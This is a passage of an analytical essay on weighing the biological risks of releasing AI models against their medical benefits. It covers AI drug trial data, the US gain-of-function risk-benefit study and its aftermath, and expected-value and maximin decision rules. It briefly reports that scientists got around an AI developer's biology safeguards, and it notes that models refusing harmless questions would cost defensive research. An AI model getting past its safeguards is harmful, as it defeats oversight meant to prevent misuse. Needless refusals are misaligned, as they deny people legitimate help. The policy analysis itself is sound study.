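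Phase 1 trials mainly test a drug's safety in a small group, phase 2 trials look for signs that it works, and phase 3 trials compare it with the alternatives in many more patients. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-generated molecules (88%) had succeeded in phase 1, which *Redefining drug discovery* compares with a historical 40% to 65%. More recent counts are lower. IQVIA (2026), a company that sells data and services to the drug industry, gives 75% for AI-enabled programmes at small firms over the latest three years, and an analysis that Heffernan cites gives 77.8%. These are only about 5 to 8 percentage points above the FDA's rule of thumb that about 70% of all drugs move on from phase 1.

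Phase 2 matters more, but few AI-enabled drugs have completed it. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a success rate of 40% for AI-focused companies, against 29% for the industry, but those companies have completed just ten trials. These are presumably all phase 2 trials, which would mean four successes. The 95% confidence interval for four successes in ten trials is about 12% to 74%, which is compatible with AI drugs doing much worse than average or more than twice as well. A later count from IntuitionLabs (2026) found that only eight of the 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials had finished phase 2.

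The investment research firm PitchBook takes this evidence as a reason to think that a drug's overall chance of success may rise from about 8% to 18%, while *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* treats the 40% as no better than the historical norm. The paper's explanation is that Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule behaves well in the body, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that do. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen biological target helps the patient, and AI has not yet made that much easier to predict. This explanation fits the numbers, but the sample is so small that several others would too.

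The most informative case is rentosertib, Insilico's drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI contributed both the target and the molecule. In a phase 2a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. However, the trial's main measure was safety, and lung capacity was a secondary one. A phase 3 trial began recruiting in September 2026, and its main results are not due before late October 2029. By contrast, Verge Genomics' candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got beyond an early trial, and *AI in Drug Discovery* lists other programmes that companies dropped or cut back after weak results.

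Harm can also come long after a release, particularly if the model is open-weight. A forecast made on release day has to cover years, and nobody can check it in time to change the decision.

### Rare successes, and harms that never happen

Suppose a model contributes to 100 research projects, of which 99 save 100 lives each and one saves a million. The typical project saves 100 lives, but the average is about 10,100. An analyst who examined 20 of the projects at random would have an 80% chance of missing the one that saves a million, and would then underestimate the total by a factor of about 100. This example illustrates Atlas's point about luck. Righetti's average death toll for epidemics also depends mostly on the very largest ones, so in both cases an estimate based on ordinary examples will probably be too low.

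Some of the most valuable uses of AI in biology would prevent the events that the risk estimates describe. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) summarises a National Academies report which found that AI models can help design vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. The Belfer Center reports that CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is exploring using AI to run small automated vaccine plants in outbreak regions. The Center also recommends using AI to detect outbreaks by combining data from clinics, wastewater and air sampling. These are mostly plans, and they come without a count of lives saved.

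Early detection might still be worth a lot. Christophe Fraser, an epidemiologist then at Imperial College London, told the 2014 symposium that once an epidemic gets going, the problem doubles in size every week. At that rate, a response that starts two weeks sooner faces a quarter as many cases. Fraser was more sceptical about how much faster vaccines would arrive, because countries also have to agree on how to regulate and run human trials. Another speaker, Laurie Garrett of the Council on Foreign Relations, said that no epidemic vaccine had ever reached the world's poor. A benefit estimate that assumes everyone gets the vaccine can therefore be badly wrong even if the science succeeds.

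To put a value on a defence, an analyst needs the probability and size of the events it defends against. Given Righetti's baseline chance of 0.15% a year and an average of 2.5 million deaths, an outbreak detector that cut the deaths in any epidemic by a tenth would save an expected 375 lives a year from deliberate epidemics alone. If the chance were 1%, it would save 2,500. Everything that makes the risk estimate uncertain therefore makes the value of the defence uncertain too. Someone who argues that AI makes attacks much more likely should also think that AI defences are worth much more.

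Practice would improve such estimates, but there are few chances to practice. Fraser contrasted pandemics with the weather, where forecasters test their models every day and get many complaints when they are wrong.

### Where the two sides differ

Fischhoff's point holds for the arithmetic, but less well for the evidence. A drug that works leaves evidence in treated patients, trial data and company announcements, but the people best placed to count its benefits usually have a commercial interest in it. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that much of the data on AI-discovered drugs comes from company disclosures instead of independent registries. Announced deal values can also mislead. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, notes that several partnerships announced at more than $5 billion paid only 2% of that upfront. The rest depends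 on the drugs passing trials, which most drugs fail.

An attack that someone gave up on may leave no record. Even when a company catches people evading its safeguards, it may not know what it has prevented. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said that working scientists had got around its biology safeguards. Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm, so an analyst could not count them as averted attacks. As far as anyone outside the company knows, blocking them would have counted as lost research.

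I doubt this means decision-makers will always overrate the benefits, because the benefits that a restriction prevents are invisible too.

Someone who dies in 2031 of a disease that becomes curable in 2033 cannot know that a different decision about releasing an AI model would have brought the cure forward, whereas a successful attack would be highly visible. The direction of the bias also depends on who is deciding. A company that profits from a release has reason to emphasize the benefits, while a regulator who expects blame for an attack but not for a late drug has reason to refuse.

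Researchers can also run better experiments on benefits than on risks, because they can randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo but can't do the same with would-be attackers. Phase 3 results for rentosertib should be available by 2030, but there is no date by which anyone will know how many people would try to start an epidemic.

### Choosing a unit

The choice of unit can change which benefit ranks higher. Suppose a drug gives 10,000 people aged 80 another healthy year each, and a vaccine saves 200 infants who each go on to live 70 healthy years. The drug averts more deaths this year (10,000 against 200), but the vaccine adds more healthy life-years (14,000 against 10,000). The drug ranks higher again if analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is usually the same for every death averted. At the US figure of $8.75 million that Righetti uses, the drug is worth $87.5 billion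 and the vaccine $1.75 billion.

Each unit also leaves something out. A count of deaths averted excludes pain, disability and how long the survivors live. Healthy life-years include these, but someone has to decide how much less a year with a given illness counts than a year without it. The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, so it tends to be lower in poorer countries, and an analyst who uses local values will give the same death less weight there. None of the three units shows who benefits.

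Time saved in research is much easier to measure and closer to what an AI model does, but patients don't benefit if the drug then waits that much longer for a trial. Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs the AI biology company Bioptimus, explains in Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value* that companies report doing in under two years what used to take them five to seven. This creates a queue for trials, because there are more candidates and not enough patients to test them on. IQVIA found that the full development time for drugs had grown longer, matching the longest of the past decade.

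Economic output is a poor measure of health benefits. Investment and licensing deals for AI drug discovery came to $46 billion in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*. That figure reflects what companies hope to earn. An expensive drug that barely works may add far more to output than a cheap vaccine that saves many lives.

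Some analysts rate benefits on a structured scale instead of using a common unit. *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research* (Greene and Casagrande, 2022) describes one such scale from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that had earlier analysed gain-of-function research for the US government. A reviewer works through a flowchart, answering up to six yes-or-no questions about whether the pathogen and the exact variants under study are circulating in people or domestic animals, or soon will be, and whether the work aims at a countermeasure. The result is one of five ratings, from "extremely uncertain benefits" to "more certain benefits". Reviewers need no special expertise and don't have to predict what the research will find.

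The scale avoids prediction by using an upper bound, for which Greene and Casagrande assume that the research succeeds completely and protects everyone from the disease. If the risk is too large even then, nobody needs to predict how well the research will go. But the rating shows how certain a benefit is, not how large, so research on a mild infection and research on a deadly one can both get the highest rating, and no one can subtract a rating from a number of expected deaths. The method also suits a project on one pathogen better than a general-purpose AI model, which might help with any disease. The upper bound for such a model is the whole burden of human illness, which is too large to rule anything out.

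### What 4.4 days are worth

If a discovery would have come anyway, the benefit of AI is that it comes sooner, and the calculation is simple. An advance that saves $N$ lives a year, brought forward by $t$ years, saves

$$\text{extra lives} = N \times t$$

Suppose the advance will save one million lives a year. That is about 2,740 a day, so bringing it forward by 4.4 days saves 12,000 lives, which equals the number of deaths Righetti's scenario adds each year. By this measure, even a small delay to medical progress seems very harmful.

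However, this comparison depends heavily on its assumptions. The 12,000 deaths recur every year that the added risk lasts, while the 4.4 days are gained only once, so ten years of risk would require the advance to come 44 days sooner. If the average harm is nearer 50,000 deaths a year, as Righetti's wide ranges imply, each year of risk requires about 18 days. Few advances save a million lives a year, and one that saves 10,000 would have to come 1.2 years sooner to offset a year of risk at 12,000 deaths. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the model speeds up the advance at all, each of these gains must be ten times as long. The treatment itself must also reach patients sooner, because an earlier discovery may save nobody if it then waits in a queue for trials.

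Still, the example shows that a benefit can matter even if someone else would have produced it eventually, because many people can die in the meantime.

### Counting only what a restriction would cost

People can also misapply the time-shift calculation by counting AI's whole benefit against a rule that would delay only a small part of it. Suppose AI as a whole will bring the million-life advance forward by two years, saving two million lives. A government is considering a rule that would limit detailed help with dangerous viruses to vetted laboratories. The rule would prevent 6,000 expected deaths from attacks, but it would also delay the advance by one day, and 2,740 people would die as a result. On these made-up figures the rule is worth having, because it would prevent more deaths than it would cause. An opponent who compares the 6,000 deaths with all two million lives will wrongly reject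 it.

$$\text{cost of a restriction} = \text{benefits without it} - \text{benefits with it}$$

This test excludes much of the evidence above. A limit on help with dangerous viruses would not affect Microsoft's diagnosis system, and it probably would not have slowed the design of a lung drug. Not releasing a model at all would forfeit far more of the benefits, so each option needs its own estimate. A narrow rule would mostly hinder work close to the danger, such as work on vaccines and antiviral drugs. The lost benefits may be a small share of AI's total benefits but a large share of its defensive ones, especially if models also refuse harmless questions.

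Supporters of a restriction can make the same mistake in reverse by crediting it with removing all the risk that AI adds, when models it doesn't cover may leave much of that risk in place.

Weighing a benefit also means asking whether a safer method would bring it. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, the philosopher Nicholas Evans (2018) examined a US rule that let officials fund certain risky pathogen experiments only if no safer, equally effective method could "address the same question". Evans objects that the rule excludes almost no experiments, because a different method nearly always answers a slightly different question. Advocates justify the experiments by the vaccines and disease surveillance they might lead to, so officials should ask whether other experiments would bring the same benefits.

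Evans compares two hypothetical experiments. The first has a 90% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 10 million people and a 0.01% chance of causing a pandemic that kills a billion. Its expected net benefit is 9 million minus 100,000, or 8.9 million lives. The second has the same probabilities, but its vaccine would save 9.9 million people and its pandemic would kill 10 million. Its expected net benefit is 8.91 million minus 1,000, or 8.909 million lives. The first experiment easily passes a test of whether benefits exceed risks, but the second would save 9,000 more lives in expectation (Evans prints 9,090).

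The example also shows how sensitive the comparison is to the benefit estimate. If the alternative vaccine would save 9.88 million people instead of 9.9 million, a difference of 0.2%, the risky experiment becomes the better choice. Nobody can estimate a vaccine's benefits that precisely. An analyst can sometimes ignore the total and estimate only how much benefit the safer route gives up. Greene and Casagrande describe an even easier case, where one option has both less risk and more benefit, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate either amount.

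Defenders of gain-of-function research reply that only these experiments can show conclusively that a virus can acquire a dangerous trait, and that scientists should be free to choose their questions. Evans answers the second argument by pointing out that society already limits that freedom to protect other people, as in research on human subjects, and that funders already favour some questions over others. The first argument is stronger, because sometimes there is no substitute for these experiments. Evans accepts that the risky methods may have been justified for developing an animal model of MERS, a coronavirus disease.

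Gryphon's study for the government found gain-of-function methods uniquely useful for nine of 24 scientific and public health goals in influenza research, and for three of 13 in coronavirus research. Safer methods could therefore serve most of the goals, at least to some extent. But these counts don't measure how valuable each goal is, and one of the nine influenza goals could be worth more than the other 15 combined. Fraser's standard at the 2014 symposium was that the benefits of work with dangerous pathogens must outweigh its opportunity costs as well as its risks. Applying that standard requires knowing what the same money and scientists would have achieved elsewhere.

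Equivalent evidence would be fairly easy to collect for AI models. A developer could give the same research problems to scientists using the restricted and unrestricted versions of a model and compare how far they get. This would measure how much the benefit depends on the version used, though not the total benefit of AI in biology.

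## What happened when the US government commissioned a full risk-benefit analysis?

The fullest attempt to weigh biological risk against benefit has been about gain-of-function research, not AI. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some of this work, paid consultants to analyse its risks and benefits, and asked an advisory board what to do next. The consultants had some advantages over anyone assessing an AI model, including records of past laboratory accidents, but they still could not express the risks and benefits in the same terms.

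### The bird flu experiments

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed roughly 60% of the people with confirmed infections, but it seldom spread between people. That year two teams reported making versions that could spread between ferrets, which virologists use because flu affects them much as it affects people. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Doherty and Thomas (2012) recall in *Dangerous for ferrets* that Fouchier's announcement was the talk of a flu conference in Malta. Both teams received US government funding, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

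The teams wanted to find genetic markers that health officials could watch for in wild viruses. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, feared that the details could also help someone make a weapon, and asked the teams to hold off publishing while it looked into the risk. In early 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* says the pause lasted more than eight months. The teams' two papers came out that year.

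In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government paused new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) reports that about 18 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) may have qualified. The pause was to last until the government had a new policy. The symposium where Haas, Fischhoff and Atlas spoke was part of the same process.

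### How Gryphon set up the comparison

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific for $1.1 million in March 2015, and the firm's 1,001-page report came out that December, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Meyer and Casagrande (2016) report in *Additional Interview Data* that 86 people were interviewed. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, Lynn Klotz (2015) of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that the commentary covers only the chapter on accidents because there was less than a month to comment.

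Gryphon measured how much riskier the research was than similar work on unmodified strains. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016), Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, explains that Gryphon chose this baseline partly because many alternatives to gain-of-function research use unmodified strains. The baseline makes sense if a laboratory would otherwise study the natural virus, but it understates the added risk if the laboratory would otherwise study something harmless.

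| Part of the study | Compared with | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Work on unmodified strains | Mostly relative risks, from a simulation |
| Misuse | Accidents, and information already in print | Partly numbers, partly judgement |
| Benefits | Other ways of reaching the same goal | Mostly words, such as "uniquely critical" |

Gryphon estimated the risk from accidents by multiplying the probability that an infection gets out of the laboratory, the probability that the outbreak escapes local control, and the harm if it does. To estimate the chance of an infection, the analysts used the chain-of-failures method that Rasmussen's team had used for nuclear reactors. Where the literature had gaps, they asked people who worked in laboratories. The researchers doing these experiments were the only people who knew many of the details, but they also had a stake in the result.

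### What Gryphon found

Gryphon estimated that, even with the most contagious flu viruses, only a small minority of laboratory accidents would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become a pandemic. A modified flu virus that spread as easily as past pandemic strains and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any natural strain then known. All the other combinations of traits posed less risk than the unmodified 1918 virus, but that is only weakly reassuring, given how many people died in 1918.

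These results apply to a virus that already has the traits in question, so an official could use the study to judge how dangerous such a virus would be, but not how likely a proposed experiment was to create it. Casagrande also warned that nobody can translate greater spread among caged ferrets into a specific rate of spread in a city.

Gryphon divided misuse into attacks on laboratories, including theft, and misuse of published findings. If an attacker secretly infected a member of the public, that person would be much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected laboratory worker, because laboratories monitor their staff and can isolate them. Gryphon calculated that one such infection every 50 to 200 years would be enough to match the risk from accidents. Based on past incidents, the analysts concluded that misuse deserved as much attention as accidents.

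This calculation is useful because it doesn't require predicting what attackers will do, but it depends on the accident estimate. If the true accident risk were ten times lower, one event every 500 to 2,000 years would match it.

For published findings, Gryphon counted a risk only if the information could help an attacker and was not already in print. It found little remaining risk for influenza and more for coronaviruses. A marginal-risk estimate for an AI model uses the same reasoning and has the same weakness. Gryphon noted that some of the published methods required skill in molecular biology, so publication had not made them usable by everyone. An AI model that helped less skilled people use published work would add a risk that this method counts as zero.

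The benefits varied by type of research. In Casagrande's summary, modifications that make flu viruses grow better were uniquely critical to producing enough vaccine, and experiments in which viruses evade a drug under development were uniquely critical to getting new drugs approved. The case for experiments like Fouchier's was weaker. They helped officials judge which animal viruses to prepare for, particularly when a virus had just emerged, but other data contributed more.

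### Why nobody could subtract one from the other

Suppose an experiment triples the risk of an accidental pandemic and is uniquely useful for choosing vaccine strains. Most people would probably approve the experiment if the risk rose from one in a billion to three in a billion, but they might not if it rose from one in a thousand to three in a thousand. "Uniquely useful" could likewise mean saving ten lives or a million.

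Gryphon gave relative risks because too much of the data needed for absolute ones was missing. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, argue that researchers could collect much of the missing data. Others have still taken an absolute figure from the report. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* puts the yearly chance that an accident in this research in the United States causes a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. The paper doubles this because Gryphon judged misuse to be about as serious as accidents, then multiplies by four, assuming that a quarter of the research is American. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide. The top of that range is 50 times the bottom, and the doubling for misuse rests on a rough judgement.

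The unequal treatment could bias a decision either way. An official might give more weight to the accident risk because it came from a simulation, or might treat a "uniquely critical" benefit as decisive without asking how large it was.

### How often would a laboratory start a pandemic?

Scientists had already argued in the journal *mBio* over the missing absolute figure. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who worked on health security in Baltimore, started with US records of laboratories handling the most dangerous pathogens. Between 2004 and 2010, high-containment laboratories had four infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. They put the chance that an infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread globally at between 5% and 60%.

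$$0.2\% \times (5\% \text{ to } 60\%) \approx 0.01\% \text{ to } 0.1\% \text{ per laboratory-year}$$

Lipsitch and Inglesby combined this with the share of people infected in past flu pandemics and a death rate of 1% to 60% among those infected. The result was an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year of this work at one laboratory. (They print 2 million deaths for the smallest pandemic, but their inputs give about 17 million, which is also consistent with the 2,000 estimate.) They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons why it might be too high or too low.

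Fouchier used the same records in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) and concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Fouchier's figure is for any onward spread, although summaries such as the one quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research* describe it as the frequency of a pandemic. The table shows how he reached his estimate and the objections that Lipsitch and Inglesby made in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

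| Fouchier's adjustment | Multiplies the probability by | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, of which the records had none | Less than 1/4 | The total still includes years of work on bacteria |
| Sealed cabinets, training and other precautions | 1/10 | The figure is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 0.35 | The historical rate already reflects vaccination |
| Prompt antiviral treatment | 0.2 | The historical rate already reflects treatment |
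| Vaccinated, treated staff give off less virus | 1/100 | 1/5 to 1/8 is more realistic, and only if someone notices the infection |
| Quarantine | 1/100 | It works only if someone notices the infection |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 1/2 | Fouchier had justified the work by its relevance to people |

Together these adjustments reduce the probability more than ten-million-fold. Three round numbers (10, 100 and 100) account for a factor of 100,000. Fouchier himself wrote that no exact figure existed for how well each precaution works.

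Fouchier's first adjustment does not justify a much lower infection rate. When an event has not happened in $n$ years of observation, the records are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly rate of up to $3/n$. The absence of infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.15%, not much lower than the original 0.2%. The real upper limit is higher still, because many of those years did not involve viruses or high-containment laboratories.

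Multiplying the effects of the precautions also assumes that they fail independently, but one unnoticed infection would defeat several at once. If staff miss one infection in ten, quarantine cannot reduce the overall risk by more than a factor of ten, however well it works for the other nine. The reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study had raised the same problem in 1978. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, in which staff took dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe. The first laboratory's precautions do little to protect people in the laboratory that receives such material.

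They also objected more generally that when a calculation gives an extremely small probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong can matter more than its result. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning is badly mistaken, and that the true risk in that case is 0.01% a year. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's estimate.

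Defenders of the experiments who argue that the risk is lower because ferrets differ from people also have to accept a lower benefit. Fouchier thought his viruses would spread less well among people than among ferrets. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied with an example in which only a quarter of the viruses from such experiments are dangerous to people. In that case, the risk falls to a quarter of the original estimate, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments are false alarms.

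### Adding up the laboratories

Klotz objected that the safety of one laboratory was the wrong thing to measure. In *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape* (2015), Klotz calculated the chance that an infection gets out of at least one of $n$ laboratories over $y$ years:

$$E = 1 - (1 - P)^{yn}$$

$P$ is the yearly chance for one laboratory. For 30 laboratories over ten years, $E$ is 45% using the CDC's figure of 0.2% and 0.03% using Fouchier's figure of one in a million. Klotz then assumed that one escape in ten would cause a pandemic and that a pandemic would kill 140 million people. Even with Fouchier's figure for infections, these assumptions give 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year.

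In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015), Fouchier said that only a little over a handful of laboratories had done this work, and that Klotz had given no reason for using 10% for onward spread instead of Fouchier's figure of about one in 100,000. Using Fouchier's figure reduces Klotz's estimate of 4,200 deaths to fewer than one. Fouchier conceded that his factor of ten for precautions needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety measures cannot stop someone from deliberately removing a virus.

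Fouchier is probably right that a well-run flu laboratory is safer than the average laboratory in the CDC's records. But nobody had measured how much safer, and his estimate is far more precise than the evidence supports. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more believable, partly because it is so wide. Its highest figure is 700 times its lowest, so an official could use it to justify very different decisions.

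### From the study to a ban

NSABB's *Working Paper on Gain of Function Studies* (2015) lists four things the board's working group considered: existing policy, Gryphon's results, the ethical issues and the views of interested groups. NIH had commissioned a separate paper on the ethical issues from the philosopher Michael Selgelid. In its 2016 report, NSABB concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight, namely those likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The board recommended that experts from several fields review such proposals before they were funded.

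The White House issued guidance along these lines in January 2017. That December the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework, and NIH lifted the pause. Officials had to judge that a project's benefits to society justified its risks. They also had to judge that no safer method could answer the same question equally well, which is the condition Evans criticised. The framework set no numerical threshold for risk or benefit.

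A policy issued in May 2024 combined this review with the rules for other dual-use biology. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a new policy.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen, if the research could seriously harm society. Research that only might produce such an outcome can still get funding, but an independent body must first confirm that it falls outside the ban. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

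Agencies had until mid-October to set up the independent body. One part of the policy gives them 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. As of early December, it was unclear from public reports whether agencies had met the October and November dates. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the new reviews are in place.

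### How much did the analysis matter?

Gryphon's analysts found that one combination of traits stood out, and the board singled out much the same combination for review in its 2016 recommendations. This doesn't prove that the study persuaded the board. The working group's paper with draft recommendations is dated only 15 days after the study, although the group's members may have seen earlier drafts of the study. The idea that a virus is most worrying when it is both contagious and deadly was also not new.

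The study has influenced the current policy much less. The government states that for some research the benefits "do not outweigh the potential risks", but it gives no estimate of either. Officials funded this kind of research subject to review in 2017 and banned it in 2026. COVID-19 and the unresolved argument about whether a laboratory accident caused it probably did more to change the policy than any new estimate of the benefits.

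The ban may also cover some work that Gryphon considered irreplaceable. One of the seven outcomes is resistance to useful drugs, and Gryphon had found that experiments with drug-resistant viruses were critical to getting new drugs approved. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, and officials are asked in a footnote to weigh benefits of this kind against the harm. It is unclear whether a large enough benefit could exempt an experiment from the ban. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

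Some of the missing accident data may become available. NIH (2026) has proposed that the institutions it funds report infections and other serious incidents involving a much wider range of biohazards. The current rules cover only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. To calculate accident rates from those reports, analysts would also need to know how many hours people spent working with each pathogen.

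### Fourteen laboratories and a product with many users

As of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. A government can inspect 14 laboratories and read every proposal before paying for it. Under the 2026 policy, the independent body has about 90 days to review each proposal. Nobody could review every question people ask an AI model that carefully.

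By Klotz's formula, if each of 10 million users had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total chance that year would be about 1%. But users differ much more than laboratories do. Almost all of them would never attempt an attack, and most of the risk comes from a few whom nobody can identify in advance. Misuse, which Gryphon could only partly quantify, is therefore the main part of the problem for AI.

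The government also has less control over AI companies, because it can cut off a virologist's grant but doesn't fund most frontier models. Jones Day (2026) notes that even in virology, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a new law. The 2026 policy doesn't cover purely computational biology unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. Nextgov reports in *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor developments in AI for biology.

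AI is easier to manage in one respect, though, because a developer can still restrict a model after release unless it has published the weights. Nobody could take back the ferret papers once they were published in 2012.

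## Which rule should turn the estimates into a decision?

The 2017 framework for gain-of-function research required officials to judge whether a project's benefits justified its risks, but gave them no method for doing so. Several methods exist, and they can lead to different decisions from the same estimates. An invented example can show where they differ.

Suppose a new model would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 2.5 million people by 0.9 percentage points, which is about the rise in Righetti's AI scenario. That adds 22,500 expected deaths a year. Released without restrictions, the model would also save $B$ lives a year through better drugs and vaccines, and nobody knows $B$ at all precisely. The developer could instead add safeguards that remove 90% of the added harm and 5% of the benefit, or could withhold the model. (The 90% and 5% are made up. How well real safeguards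 perform is a question for later.)

| Option | Lives saved a year | Expected added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | $B$ | 22,500 |
| Safeguarded release | $0.95B$ | 2,250 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 |

### Expected value

To maximise expected value, a risk manager multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Safeguarded release beats unrestricted release if

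$$0.95B - 2{,}250 > B - 22{,}500, \quad \text{so} \quad B < 405{,}000$$

and it beats withholding if $0.95B$ is more than 2,250, which means $B$ above about 2,370.

This is a break-even analysis, which finds how large an unknown benefit must be to change the decision. The two break-even points are far apart, so a rough idea of $B$ is enough. If an advance would save a million lives a year, then for each year of release a model would have to bring it forward by 21 hours to justify safeguarded release over withholding, and by 148 days to justify dropping the safeguards.

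The gap is wide because the invented safeguards are good. If they remove a share $r$ of the harm $H$ and a share $c$ of the benefit, safeguarded release is the best option when

$$\frac{1-r}{1-c}\,H < B < \frac{r}{c}\,H$$

Some value of $B$ satisfies this whenever $r$ is larger than $c$. But if the safeguards removed only half the harm and reduced the benefit by 20%, the range would shrink to between about 14,000 and 56,000, and a rough estimate of $B$ might no longer be enough.

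People often object to expected value because nobody knows the probabilities. In *The Ethics of Gain-of-Function Studies*, the bioethicist Resnik worked through a simplified decision about publishing a bird flu experiment. Full publication had a 25% chance of saving 4,000 people, a 25% chance of an accident that would kill eight, and a small chance of misuse that would kill 10,000. Its expected net gain was 988 lives, compared with 398 for publishing with details removed and zero for not publishing. (The slide lists the chance of misuse as 0.0001, but the calculation uses 0.001.) Resnik then warned that the estimated chance of misuse could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

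That is a fair warning, but an error matters only if it moves an estimate past a break-even point. In Resnik's example, full publication has an expected net gain of 898 lives if the chance of misuse is 1%, and a slight net loss at 10%. People can then discuss whether 10% is credible, which is easier than discussing the exact figure. Similarly, in the AI example, if $B$ is 50,000, safeguarded release is the best option for any added harm between about 2,800 and 475,000 deaths a year.

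Another complaint is that expected value treats a 1% chance of a million deaths as no worse than 10,000 certain ones. Selgelid, in *Gain-of-Function Research*, notes that people commonly mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and that this is not obviously irrational. A risk manager can allow for it by giving deaths from an attack extra weight. Counting each of them twice doubles both break-even points, to about 4,740 and 810,000, so anyone whose estimate of $B$ lies well inside the range can be fairly risk-averse and still reach the same decision. (Whether it is fair to add up different people's lives in this way is a separate objection.)

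### Cost-benefit analysis in money

Cost-benefit analysis is an expected-value calculation with everything converted to money. If only lives are at stake, and each has the same value, the conversion doesn't change the decision. It matters when the analyst also counts lost sales, the cost of running safeguards, or scientists' time.

The safeguards prevent 20,250 deaths a year, which is worth about $177 billion a year at the US value of a statistical life ($8.75 million) and about $26 billion at the lowest of Righetti's global values ($1.3 million). If the safeguards also cost the economy $50 billion a year in lost business, and we ignore $B$ for now, an analyst using the US value would keep them and one using the lowest value would drop them. A pandemic would kill people in every country, so neither value is obviously the right one.

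In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety, put the value of preventing a death at about £1 million. It derived this from the figure the transport department used to appraise road schemes. HSE considers higher values appropriate for risks to which people are especially averse, so a road-safety figure is probably too low for a deliberate epidemic, though no one knows by how much.

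HSE's main reservation about cost-benefit analysis is that it sets no upper limit on risk, so large enough profits can justify any number of deaths. Defenders can reply that a regulator who refuses to put a price on safety still does so implicitly, by requiring some precautions and not others, and that critics can at least challenge a stated price. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but a weaker reason to base the decision on it alone, and HSE treats the result as one factor among several.

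### Maximin and precaution

When people don't know the probabilities, they can use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Resnik gives the example of someone offered $1,000 to play Russian roulette without knowing whether the gun is loaded. Under maximin they should refuse, which seems right. In his other example, someone invited to give a talk in Washington should also refuse because the plane might crash, which seems too cautious.

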